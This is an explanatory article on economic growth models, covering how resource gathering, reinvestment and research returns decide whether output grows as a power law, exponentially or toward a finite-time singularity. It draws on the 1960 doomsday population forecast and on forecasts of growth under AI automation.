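# Growth models in which labour and capital gather natural resources, and whether they reach a finite-time singularity

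## What does it mean for a growth model to reach infinity in finite time?

An economic growth model is a set of equations for how an economy's output changes when people put part of that output back into producing more. Classical economists built their models around land, labour and capital, and treated land as fixed, so a larger economy had more workers and ploughs but the same fields. In other models, some labour and capital go into mining, drilling, farming and power generation, so a larger economy also gathers more ore, fuel, food and electricity. This creates a feedback loop in which more resources raise output, and more output allows more gathering.

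In some models with feedback loops of this kind, output becomes infinite at a definite date. This is called a finite-time singularity. Whether resource gathering can cause one, alone or with the help of technology, matters to a current argument about economies in which machines do most of the work. Some forecasters hold that physical inputs would not limit such an economy, because it would gather them faster as it grew.

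### Inputs, reinvestment and returns to scale

A production function is a formula that gives output, Y, from the inputs that go into making it. The form that economists use most often, the Cobb–Douglas function, multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

Y = A · K^α · L^β · R^ρ

Here K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles), L is labour, R is the yearly flow of natural resources, and A is the level of technology, or know-how for turning inputs into output. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. If α is 0.3, one percent more capital raises output by about 0.3 percent.

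The sum of the exponents on the physical inputs determines the returns to scale. Doubling capital, labour and resources together multiplies output by 2^(α+β+ρ), which is exactly two when the exponents sum to one. Economists call this constant returns, and usually defend it by arguing that a second copy of every factory, worker and mine should yield a second copy of the output. A sum above one means increasing returns. Technology, A, differs from the physical inputs because a second factory needs its own drills but can use the same instructions as the first. With constant returns, doubling both A and the physical inputs quadruples output.

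An input is accumulable if it grows when people reinvest output in it. Capital is accumulable because a society consumes most of what it makes and turns the rest into new machines. An input is fixed if its amount does not respond to output, like land in the classical models. An economy can have constant returns to all its inputs together and still have diminishing returns to the accumulable ones. For example, if land has an exponent of 0.1 and the other inputs have exponents that sum to 0.9, doubling everything except land multiplies output by only 2^0.9, or about 1.87, and each later doubling has the same effect.

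### Three growth regimes

Let K now stand for all the accumulable inputs taken together, and write the total exponent on them as 1 + ε. The quantity ε, the excess returns, is the amount by which that exponent exceeds one. With suitable units, output is K^(1+ε). If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output each year, K obeys

dK/dt = s · K^(1+ε)

Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate, s · K^ε. A positive ε makes the growth rate rise as the economy gets larger, and a negative ε makes it fall. To solve the equation when ε is not zero, divide by K^(1+ε) and integrate from the starting value K0:

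K(t) = (K0^(−ε) − s·ε·t)^(−1/ε)

With ε below zero, the term in brackets increases at a constant speed and K rises as a power of time. There is no ceiling on K, but its growth rate sinks towards zero. With ε exactly zero the integration gives K0 · e^(st) instead, which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. With ε above zero, the bracket shrinks at a constant speed until nothing is left of it, and since its exponent is negative, K is infinite at that moment. The date is

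t = 1 / (s · ε · K0^ε)

This third regime is hyperbolic growth. With s = 0.2 a year, K0 = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1/(0.2 × 0.1 × 1), or 50 years. The table shows three economies that start at the same size and growth rate, 20 percent a year, and differ only in ε.

| Years elapsed | K when ε = −0.1 | K when ε = 0 | K when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
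| 25 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 45 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 50 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After ten years the three are close enough that an economist with patchy statistics might not be able to tell them apart. The right-hand column can reach infinity because its doubling times shrink by a constant proportion. The first doubling takes 3.35 years, and each later one takes about 93 percent as long as the one before. These intervals add up to 50 years even though there are infinitely many of them. In the exponential economy every doubling takes about 3.5 years, so only a finite number fit in any finite period.

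In the formula for the date, s · K0^ε is the growth rate at the start, so the time to the singularity is one divided by the product of ε and that growth rate. An economy now growing at 3 percent a year would have 33 years left if ε were 1, and 333 years if it were 0.1. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive power is enough to produce a singularity, however small. But with ε at 0.001 the same economy would need some 33,000 years, and nobody would expect one equation to hold for so long, so a singularity has little practical importance when ε is that small.

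Growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity in finite time if the growth rate rises too slowly with size. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a technical paper on the world economy since prehistory, gives the example of a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee. Growth rates in Lee's model depend on the logarithms of population and technology, and the solutions are double exponentials, which can accelerate without limit but are finite at every date.

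The other refinement is depreciation, which subtracts a constant fraction of K each year as machines wear out and skills fade. With ε negative, K stops growing at the level where investment only just replaces what wears out. With ε positive, an economy that starts below a certain threshold shrinks, and one that starts above it heads for the singularity. Roodman ran a simulation with four accumulable inputs (technology, capital, population and skills) in which population started at 1 and the other three at a common lower value. When that value was 0.03117, the economy stagnated for a long time and then exploded. When it was 0.03107, the economy decayed.

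### The 1960 population forecast

The best-known use of the hyperbolic curve is in *Doomsday*, a short article in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), which fitted the curve to world population rather than output. Biologists normally assumed that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three engineers proposed the reverse for a species that communicates. They argued that humans form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow faster than a small one.

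Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them by least squares. In the notation above, ε came out at about 1.01, so the growth rate had risen almost in proportion to the number of people. When ε is near 1, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains before the singularity. The fitted date of the singularity was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. The precision was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to what the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

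That date has now passed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that the formula required the population to be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For 1 July 2026, the formula implies more than 450 billion people, growing at roughly 265 percent a year. The United Nations projection for that day, reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population*, is 8.30 billion, with growth of 0.83 percent over the year.

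The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1963, at over 2 percent a year (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). The mechanism behind the curve had therefore stopped working three decades before the failure was obvious in the population total. Testing a hyperbolic model only against population levels will detect such a failure late.

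The data never determined the date precisely either. When Johansen and Sornette returned to the population data in 2001, they tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three fit the recent acceleration. Using population and economic data together, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years. A close fit to two thousand years of history is compatible with a wide range of dates, and with no singularity at all if the relation between size and growth changes.

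It did change. Families chose to have fewer children, which broke the link that the extrapolation relied on. In Cohen's explanation, von Foerster made no allowance for that choice. The 1960 article did discuss a deliberate control on births, which it called a "peoplo-stat", and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads that discussion as evidence that von Foerster never expected the doomsday.

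### Why the Solow model has no singularity

Most economists learn growth theory from a model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. In its simplest form, output is A · K^α · L^(1−α), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. People invest a constant fraction of output in capital, so capital responds to output. Labour and technology instead grow at constant percentage rates that the modeller chooses beforehand. Economists call such inputs exogenous, and call an input endogenous when the model itself determines its growth.

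Capital is then the only accumulable input. With α at 0.3, a common illustrative value, the excess returns are 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, far into the range where growth fades. The economy keeps growing because labour and technology grow at rates set outside the model. In the long run, output grows at the growth rate of labour plus 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of technology. If both grow at 1 percent a year, output grows at about 2.4 percent. A higher saving rate makes the economy larger but does not change its long-run growth rate. The model can never reach infinity in finite time, because output does not affect the growth of labour or technology.

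*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, shows what happens when investment also improves technology. Its example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills would by itself double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. In the next generation, investing those four units raises each input from two units to six, and output rises from 4 to 36. Growth speeds up each generation, which it could not keep doing if technology stood still or improved at a preset rate.

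Roodman concludes that Solow built steady growth into his model rather than deriving it. This is mathematically correct, because if every input responds to output, a constant positive growth rate requires the exponents to balance exactly, and a slight change in any of them destroys it. But Solow's choice had an empirical defence, since output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Solow also thought infinity was a poor prediction for a theory to make, and quipped that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and another for it to pass "any stated bound before Christmas". Growth looks less steady over the longer record, and a hyperbolic curve that Roodman fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity around 2047.

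### When labour counts as accumulable

Whether labour belongs inside K depends on the period and on who or what does the work. For most of history, population responded to output. More food kept more people alive, the extra people produced more food, and population grew until living standards fell back to near subsistence. The economist Michael Kremer used this in a 1993 model by holding income per person at the subsistence level, so that population rises and falls with output. When population responds this way, labour can be accumulated like capital, but more slowly.

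In rich countries, extra output now goes more into schooling and comfort than into additional children. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while the country became many times richer. For a present-day economy with human workers, treating labour as exogenous is more accurate than treating it as accumulable. This change is a large part of why growth stopped following the 1960 curve.

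Machines could restore the old link, because the equations do not require workers to be human. If computers and robots can do a job, an employer can add workers by buying equipment, and the supply of labour grows with investment. Labour and capital then become a single input that can be accumulated, and their exponents are added together.

A rapid takeoff is a period in which AI and robots replace most human labour and the economy doubles within a few years. It does not require a singularity, since exponential growth with a three-year doubling time also qualifies. For comparison, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

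If natural resources stay fixed, constant returns to all the physical inputs mean that the exponents of the accumulable inputs sum to less than one, even when K includes labour. In the illustrative version of Roodman's model, capital, population and skills have exponents of 0.3 each, and fixed natural resources have the remaining 0.1. Without technological progress, ε is therefore −0.1. This is the first of the three economies in the table. Its growth rate falls from 20 percent a year to 10 percent over half a century because the supply of resources does not grow with everything else.

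## How does putting labour and capital into resource gathering change the growth path?

Real economies respond to a shortage of ore, fuel or electricity by sending some workers and machines to get more. The supply of resources then grows with the economy, but fewer workers and machines are left to make everything else.

A small model with constant technology shows how much this response changes growth. K again stands for labour and capital together, so the model describes either a society whose population rises with output or an automated one.

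### How much to put into gathering

Let K_R be the part of K that works in gathering. The remainder, K − K_R, turns the gathered resources into output:

R = e · K_R^θ

Y = (K − K_R)^(1−ρ) · R^ρ

The constant e measures how productive gathering is and is unrelated to the e of exponential growth. The exponent ρ is the resource share, so one percent more resources raises output by ρ percent. The exponent θ, the gathering returns, is the percentage rise in resources from one percent more labour and capital in gathering. For example, doubling the number of drilling crews and rigs doubles the amount of oil brought up if θ is 1, raises it by 41 percent if θ is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if θ is 0.

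To find the best division of K, write g for the share that works in gathering and substitute the first equation into the second:

Y = e^ρ · (1 − g)^(1−ρ) · g^(ρθ) · K^(1−ρ+ρθ)

The size of the economy appears only in the last factor, so the best g is the same at every size. Moving a little K into gathering raises output through g^(ρθ) and lowers it through (1 − g)^(1−ρ). The two effects cancel when ρθ/g equals (1 − ρ)/(1 − g), which gives

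g = ρθ / (1 − ρ + ρθ)

With a resource share of 0.1 and θ at 1, the economy should put 10 percent of its labour and capital into gathering. With θ at 0.5, it should put in only 5.3 percent, because gathering responds less to effort. Allocations near the optimum lose little output. With θ at 1, putting only 5 percent into gathering would reduce output by about 2 percent, and putting in 20 percent would reduce it by under 4 percent.

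The growth regime depends on the exponent on K, which is 1 − ρ(1−θ), so the excess returns are ε = −ρ(1−θ). Any constant division of K gives the same exponent, so a badly chosen share makes the economy poorer at each size but doesn't change its growth regime.

### Fixed and gathered resources compared

With fixed resources, θ is 0 and ε is −ρ, so K grows only as a power of time. When θ is 1, gathering fully offsets the drag from scarce resources, so ε is zero and growth is exponential. Only a θ above 1 makes ε positive and produces a singularity without any contribution from technology.

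The table uses a resource share of 0.1 and a reinvestment rate of 20 percent a year. It sets the units, including the constant e, so that K and output both start at 1 in every row. The economies therefore differ only in how their growth rates change with size.

| Gathering returns θ | Share of K in gathering | Exponent on K | K after 10 years | K after 30 years | K after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
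| 0 (fixed resources) | 0% | 0.90 | 6.2 | 110 | 59,049 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.95 | 6.7 | 190 | 1.05 million |
| 1 (full gathering) | 10% | 1.00 | 7.4 | 403 | 485 million |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | 1.05 | 8.2 | 1,253 | infinite |

Holding resources fixed hardly slows growth in the first decade, but the gap widens later. An economy with fixed resources needs about 11 years to reach the size that an economy with full gathering reaches in 10, 41 years to reach the size it reaches in 30, and 319 years to reach the size it reaches in 100. A forecast for the next two or three decades could therefore use the wrong resource assumption and still get the order of magnitude nearly right, but a forecast for a century could not.

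After 30 years, the economy in the table's top row produces 69 times its original output from the same yearly flow of ore and energy. The Cobb–Douglas form allows this because it lets labour and capital replace resources without limit. If they were poor substitutes, the drag would be much worse. The economy with full gathering doesn't rely on this substitution, but its resource flow must grow as fast as everything else, 403-fold in 30 years and 485 million-fold in a century, and no planet could supply the latter.

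Depreciation widens the gap between the rows. Suppose that 5 percent of K wears out each year. With full gathering, growth drops from 20 to 15 percent a year and stays there. With fixed resources, K now has a ceiling of (0.2/0.05)^10, or about a million times its starting size. At 10 percent depreciation, the ceiling is 1,024 times the starting size. With a small resource share, the ceiling can be so high that the economy would take centuries to approach it.

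### What determines the gathering returns

The copying argument for constant returns applies to a mine only if the deposit is copied too. A second crew with a second set of machines will double the ore only if it has a deposit as good as the first. So θ is 1 if there are many equally good deposits, and lower if the crews have to share one.

Suppose the natural endowment N is fixed, and that doubling both K_R and N would double the resources gathered, so that R = e · K_R^θ · N^(1−θ). Output then has exponents of 1 − ρ(1−θ) on K and ρ(1−θ) on N, which sum to one. An economy that gathers its resources is therefore mathematically the same as one on fixed land, except that the land has a smaller share. For example, gathering with ρ = 0.1 and θ = 0.5 gives the same growth path as a completely fixed resource with a share of 0.05.

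This smaller share corresponds to what economists call resource rent. In a competitive market, the users of resources pay a fraction ρ of total output for them. A fraction ρθ of output pays for the workers and machines that do the gathering, and the remaining ρ(1−θ) is rent, which goes to the owners of the mines and fields. Our World in Data calculates rent as the price of a commodity minus its average production cost, multiplied by the quantity extracted. In the model, rent's share of output equals the drag on growth. Total spending on raw materials would overstate the drag, because much of that spending pays for inputs that can themselves be accumulated. Actual rents are only a rough guide to the drag, because they also include profits from cartels and temporary shortages.

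The drag is probably small at present. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of how automation could affect growth, put the natural resource share below 5 percent and found no appreciable rise. They model an automated economy with a fixed factor, which they call land. If technology improves at a rate set outside the model, long-run growth equals that rate divided by land's share. With a 5 percent share, technology improving at 1 percent a year would therefore support growth of 20 percent a year. If technology stays constant, the economy eventually stops growing.

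No general argument determines the value of θ. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 paper on whether AI could push growth above 30 percent a year, accepts constant returns to all physical inputs together. But it also points out that some of those inputs may not be accumulable, and that theory alone cannot establish how many.

A θ above 1 would require economies of scale in gathering itself. Some exist, since a railway built for one mine can serve several more, and a large port costs less per tonne than a small one. To cause a singularity, they would have to outweigh the exhaustion of the best sites across the whole resource sector, and keep doing so as the sector grew many times over. Even then the effect would be weak, because ρ multiplies it. With ρ at 0.1 and θ at 1.1, the economy in the table would take 500 years to reach infinity.

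### When labour does not accumulate

So far every worker has been part of K, so reinvestment has produced more workers as well as more machines. In a present-day economy with human workers, it mostly produces machines. A production function with labour listed separately shows how much this matters:

Y = K^0.3 · L^0.6 · R^0.1

K is now capital alone. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) used the same three shares as an illustration, with land in place of gathered resources. Suppose that gathering has constant returns to capital and labour together and uses them in the same proportions as the rest of the economy. Labour's exponent is twice capital's, so R is proportional to K^(1/3) · L^(2/3). Substituting this into the production function adds a third of the resource exponent of 0.1 to capital's 0.3 and two thirds to labour's 0.6, so output is proportional to K^0.33 ·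 L^0.67.

The exponent on what people can accumulate is therefore only about a third, even though doubling both the miners and their machines would double the ore mined. The next table compares the four possible cases.

| What accumulates | Exponent with fixed resources | Exponent with full gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Capital only | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Capital and labour | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Gathering resources adds at most 0.1 to the combined exponent on accumulable inputs, while making labour accumulable adds at least 0.6. With constant labour and technology and a 20 percent reinvestment rate, capital grows 48-fold and output 3.2-fold in a century if resources are fixed. If people gather resources, capital grows 54-fold and output 3.8-fold. If 5 percent of capital also wears out each year, capital in the gathering economy stops growing at 8 times its original level, because extra equipment such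 as drilling rigs adds little output without more workers to operate it.

Gathering helps a society whose population grows for reasons unrelated to output. If labour grows at 1 percent a year, an economy with fixed resources eventually grows at 0.86 percent, so output per person slowly falls. With full gathering, population growth no longer strains resources and output grows as fast as population, so output per person holds steady but does not rise.

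In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) used the difference between accumulable and non-accumulable labour to explain why growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating. In Davidson's account, the shift to smaller families, known as the demographic transition, made labour non-accumulable in the late nineteenth century, and capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns.

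Automation would move an economy from the top row of the table to the bottom one. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can replace workers completely, accumulating machines gives exponential growth even with constant technology. Using a similar model, *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates that the computing needed to do one worker's job would cost about $15,000. It calculates that an economy investing at least 20 percent of its output would then grow by more than 30 percent a year. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots and depends on an uncertain figure for how much computation a human brain performs.

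Neither of these models includes natural resources. Leaving them out while keeping constant returns to labour and capital has the same effect on growth as setting θ to 1, because it assumes that the materials for each new machine never become harder to obtain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* accounts for physical requirements, using American data on what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs. It calculates the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest the economy could grow if robots or AIs replaced every worker at no cost and all output were reinvested. In this calculation, steelmaking can double only if the supply of ore, coal and electricity doubles too, so mining and power generation must grow as fast as the factories.

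### Fixed land in the older models

The classical economists reached gloomier conclusions because they did not expect effort to increase the supply of land much. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that food production has diminishing returns to labour, so population growth must end in hunger. *Mathematical Growth Models*, an economics lesson, gives an example in which a society grows 1,000 units of food plus one for each person. Food per person falls as the population grows, and under the lesson's rule for how population responds to food, the society settles at 1,000 people with two units each.

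David Ricardo, writing two decades later, allowed for land of different quality. A growing population moves onto poorer land, where the same work yields less grain, and the owners of the good land can charge rent for its advantage. This is already a model of gathering with θ between 0 and 1, because farmers can extend the cultivated area, but each extension brings in less than the one before.

Ronald Lee's 1988 model expresses the Malthusian idea as a system of equations for long-run history. As Roodman describes it, natural resources are the one fixed factor, and population and technology both respond to the state of the economy. Kremer's model builds on Lee's and has the production function Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α), where p is population and T is land. Kremer holds land constant, and population adjusts to keep income per person at subsistence.

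Population in Kremer's model therefore stays constant if technology does. Land's share determines how much an improvement in technology raises population. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of this share, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies did some work outside farming. Doubling A lets the economy support eight times as many people if land's share is one third, and 1,024 times as many if it is one tenth and capital has no separate role.

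In both Lee's and Kremer's models, all lasting growth has to come from technology. Replacing their fixed land with full gathering would let population and output grow exponentially at constant technology, as long as settlers kept finding land as good as what they already farmed. That may describe a frontier society fairly well for a few generations, but not a country whose good land is already farmed. Research on population still uses the fixed version. For example, Eden and Kuruc's *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* expresses the Malthusian concern through natural resources in fixed supply, and compares it with the benefit of having more people to produce ideas.

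### Harvested forests and fisheries

Economists returned to natural resources in the 1970s, but the standard model of that decade assumes that extraction requires no labour or capital. Groth (2015), in the lecture notes *Natural resources and economic growth*, explains that economists count it as a one-sector model for this reason, even though it contains both manufacturing and extraction. Sriket and Suen (2019), in *Sources of Economic Growth in Models with Non-Renewable Resources*, make the same assumption. In such models, people choose how quickly to use oil, but extracting it never takes workers out of factories.

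Models of renewable resources more often include the labour and capital that harvesting requires, and also show how θ can change as the harvest grows. In *Interdependence of Growth, Structure, Size and Resource Consumption During an Economic Growth* (2021), capital and labour are combined in fixed proportions to extract a resource. When the equipment runs at full capacity, extraction is proportional to both the amount of equipment and the remaining stock. The stock regrows fastest at half the maximum the environment can support, and slowly when it is very small or close to that maximum.

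For a fishery with these properties, the sustainable catch is proportional to u(1 − u), where u is the fleet's size as a fraction of the size that would wipe out the fish. Doubling u from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the sustainable catch by 78 percent. Doubling it again to 0.4 adds 50 percent, and another doubling to 0.8 cuts the catch by a third. Gathering returns are close to 1 for a very small fleet, fall to zero at u = 0.5, and are negative beyond that.

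Short-term catches may not show this decline. Zhang's *Economic Growth and Dynamics of Renewable Resource* assumes that doubling capital and labour doubles the harvest from a given stock, so θ is 1 before the stock changes. But larger harvests reduce the stock, and the economy in Zhang's simulations settles at an equilibrium instead of growing forever. Someone who measured θ from one season's catches could therefore mistake a bounded resource for one that allows exponential growth.

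An economy can avoid overfishing by holding its harvest at a sustainable level, but this is then the same as the case of fixed resources. Groth shows that with a constant harvest, constant population and no technical progress, a society can sustain constant consumption forever but cannot keep increasing it. Harvesting at the highest sustainable level is also risky, because if the stock falls slightly and the harvest does not, regrowth no longer replaces what people take and the stock keeps shrinking.

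The model in *Endogenous Growth of Population and Income Depending on Resource and Knowledge* (Prskawetz, Feichtinger and colleagues, 1994) is the closest to the gathering model. Some workers harvest fish, crops or wood, which industry uses as an input, while others produce knowledge. Resources do not constrain growth as long as they regenerate at least as fast as the harvest grows. However, unconstrained and sustainable growth seemed impossible with the simple, constant policies that the researchers tried.

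*Renewable Resources in an Endogenously Growing Economy* (Elíasson and Turnovsky, 2002) reports an even harsher result from Herbertsson's 1999 model, which has open access to the resource and divides capital between harvesting and other work in fixed proportions. Harvesting equipment grows with total capital, and eventually the resource goes extinct because it can regrow only at a limited rate. When θ stays at 1, the same rule of giving harvesting a constant share of a growing K sustains exponential growth.

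Elíasson and Turnovsky's model combines lasting growth with a healthy fishery. It was inspired by Iceland, where fishing and fish processing fell from 15 percent of output to about 10 percent in the decade to 2000. Harvesting uses labour, with diminishing returns, and the catch settles at a constant level while the rest of the economy grows at a steady rate. The fishery slows growth slightly because it takes workers away from the sector that produces capital.

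Growth can continue in this model because the rest of the economy does not need the fish. Iceland exports the fish to pay for imported consumer goods, so a constant catch limits those imports but not the production of machines. The model also assumes that know-how improves as capital accumulates, which makes every worker more productive. This effect does not depend on gathering, and it keeps the returns to capital from diminishing even though the number of workers is fixed.

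## What must be added for output to reach infinity?

In Elíasson and Turnovsky's model of Iceland, know-how improves as a by-product of investment. Societies can also improve technology directly by spending part of their output on research. New technology provides the increasing returns that gathering lacks, so an economy with full gathering grows exponentially when its technology is constant and hyperbolically when some of its investment goes into research.

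### Research paid for out of output

Let technology, A, multiply output in the gathering model. Leaving out constants,

Y = A · K^(1−ρ(1−θ))

The economy spends a fraction s of its output on new labour and capital, and another part on research:

dK/dt = s · Y

dA/dt = s_A · A^φ · Y

The coefficient s_A combines the fraction of output spent on research with the amount of technology each unit of spending buys. The exponent φ, the research returns, describes how existing technology affects the yield of further research. If φ is zero, a unit of output always buys the same improvement. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier. If φ is −3, doubling technology cuts the yield of research to an eighth (2^(−3) = 1/8).

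Output appears in both equations, so dividing the second by the first removes it:

dA/dK = (s_A/s) · A^φ

For φ below 1, collecting the powers of A on the left and integrating gives

A^(1−φ) = (1−φ) · (s_A/s) · K + constant

The constant depends on the starting point and matters less and less as K grows. In the long run A is therefore proportional to K^(1/(1−φ)). That exponent is the technology feedback:

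ψ = 1/(1−φ)

One percent more labour and capital comes with ψ percent more technology. For φ = −3, ψ is 0.25, so K has to grow 16-fold for technology to double. Putting K^ψ in place of A in the production function gives a total exponent on K of 1 − ρ(1−θ) + ψ, and the excess returns are

ε = ψ − ρ(1−θ)

Without depreciation, output reaches infinity at a finite date if ψ is greater than ρ(1−θ), the share of output that goes to resource owners as rent.

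The next table uses φ = −3, a reinvestment rate of 20 percent a year and a resource share of 0.3, which is far above today's share. K, A and Y all start at 1.

| Gathering returns θ | Excess returns ε | K after 10 years | K after 20 years | K after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed resources) | −0.05 | 6.7 | 38 | 3,325 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 7.4 | 55 | 22,026 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 9.3 | 165 | infinite |
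| 1 (full gathering) | 0.25 | 16 | infinite | infinite |

With fixed resources there is no singularity, because the drag of 0.3 is larger than the technology feedback of 0.25. Gathering resources lowers the drag, which falls to 0.25 when θ is 1/6. Above that value output reaches infinity in finite time, after 50 years if θ is 0.5 and after 20 years if θ is 1.

Technology in these economies initially improves at 5 percent a year, which is very fast. Cutting s_A to a fifth of its value lowers that initial rate to 1 percent and delays the singularity under full gathering from year 20 to year 27. Spending less on research does not change the growth regime, because s_A does not appear in the formula for ε.

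The resource share matters more. With a share of 0.05, roughly the upper limit of what Trammell and Korinek found, the drag cannot exceed 0.05, and a technology feedback of 0.25 outweighs it even if nobody can gather more resources. The singularity then comes after 25 years with fixed resources and after 20 with full gathering. Gathering determines whether there is a singularity only when the resource share is larger than ψ, so at today's small share it only brings the date forward.

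An argument based on energy gives the same result. While the environment has unused energy, a civilisation with constant technology can keep copying its power stations and machines, so it grows exponentially. If technology improves as the civilisation grows, each new machine produces more than the last, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

Technology can sometimes produce a singularity without physical expansion. If K is constant, output is proportional to A, and the research equation becomes dA/dt = s_A · A^(1+φ). A then reaches infinity in finite time only if φ is above zero. If φ is zero or below, a singularity also requires a growing physical economy to supply research with more resources. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

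### How fast research gets harder

Research seems to be getting harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep income per person growing steadily. Roodman recalculated their estimate for an equation in which research is funded from output, and got a φ of about −3.

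A negative φ weakens the technology feedback but never eliminates it. Doubling research effort every 13 years is difficult when researchers are people who take decades to raise and train. In an automated economy growing at 20 percent a year, research effort would double every three and a half years if it remained a constant share of output.

The full version of Roodman's model has five inputs:

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3 · R^0.1

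In this equation K is capital alone, P is population, H is skills and R is natural resources, which stay fixed. Each of the other inputs grows by its own investment rate times output, adjusted by a power of technology, and loses a constant fraction each year. Roodman chose these values for illustration:

| Input | Exponent in production | Investment rate | Power of technology in investment | Yearly loss |
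|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1 | 0.025 | −0.5 | 0.1% |
| Capital | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 3% |
| Population | 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.1 | 2% |
| Skills | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 2% |

The −0.5 in the first row is φ. The small powers for population and skills represent the demographic transition, and their effects cancel in the condition for explosive growth.

Fixed resources with a share of 0.1 slow this economy down, but it can still explode unless φ is below −9. The formula for ε gives the same threshold, since 1/(1−φ) equals 0.1 when φ is −9. Even the pessimistic estimate of −3 is well above that. If the fixed share were 0.3, the threshold would be about −2.3, and a φ of −3 would be too low for the economy to explode.

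With constant returns to everything except technology, as under full gathering, any positive effect of technology on output is enough for output to reach infinity. The table below shows how many years economies take to reach the singularity if they start at 20 percent growth and have no depreciation.

| Research returns φ | Technology feedback ψ | Full gathering | Fixed resources, share 0.1 | Fixed resources, share 0.3 |
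|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 10 | 12.5 | 25 |
| −3 | 0.25 | 20 | 33 | never |
| −9 | 0.10 | 50 | never | never |

"Any positive effect" can therefore still leave the singularity very far off. With φ at −99, full gathering and this starting rate, it would take 500 years.

Depreciation does not change the threshold for φ. The decay of the poorer economy in Roodman's simulations depends on the tiny yearly loss of technology. If knowledge never decayed, research would accumulate even in a poor economy, and that economy would eventually take off.

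The results above also assume that labour accumulates, through births or machines. If it does not, the exponent on K under full gathering is only about 0.33, as in the earlier example with human workers. A singularity then requires ψ above 0.67, which means φ above −0.5. If resources are also fixed, with a share of 0.1, the threshold for φ rises only slightly, to about −0.43.

If φ is −3 and the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, output growth in an economy with human workers and full gathering settles at 1.6 percent a year, or 1.33 percent if resources are fixed. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research is paid for inside the model, but long-run growth in income per person depends on population growth. With the same research returns, the economy would reach a singularity in 20 years if labour could be accumulated and growth started at 20 percent a year.

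### What economic history shows

Kremer's model combines the historical link between food and population with the idea that a larger population makes more discoveries. In its basic version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Population follows technology, so the growth rate of population is also proportional to its size, and ε is 1. Fixed land slows this process but does not prevent the singularity, because people can keep raising the yield of each field.

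Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years. According to Roodman, the estimated exponent linking population growth to population size was 1.22 for the data up to 1960.

Roodman applied a related equation to world output. It has the same reinvestment and depreciation terms, plus random shocks, so events such as a plague or a lucky invention can change the path of output. Fitting it to output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median explosion date was 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the estimated probability of no explosion was about 10^(−69).

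That exponent applies to output, while ε applies to accumulable inputs. Since Y is K^(1+ε), an exponent of 0.55 on output corresponds to an ε of about 1.2. Assuming constant returns to conventional inputs, Roodman converted the estimate into research returns of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so discoveries did not clearly make later ones harder over the whole period. By contrast, recent American data give research returns of −3, which would imply an exponent on output of only 0.2. Unless research returns have changed, one of the two estimates must be a poor guide to future research.

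The fit also gets worse in recent times. Growth was surprisingly fast during the Industrial Revolution, and since 1960 each observation falls lower in the range that the fitted model allows. A smooth hyperbolic curve with an exponent of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, but world output was growing at less than 4 percent. The minuscule probability of no explosion depends on the equation being correct, and the years since 1960 are evidence against it, at least for a period in which richer families have fewer children.

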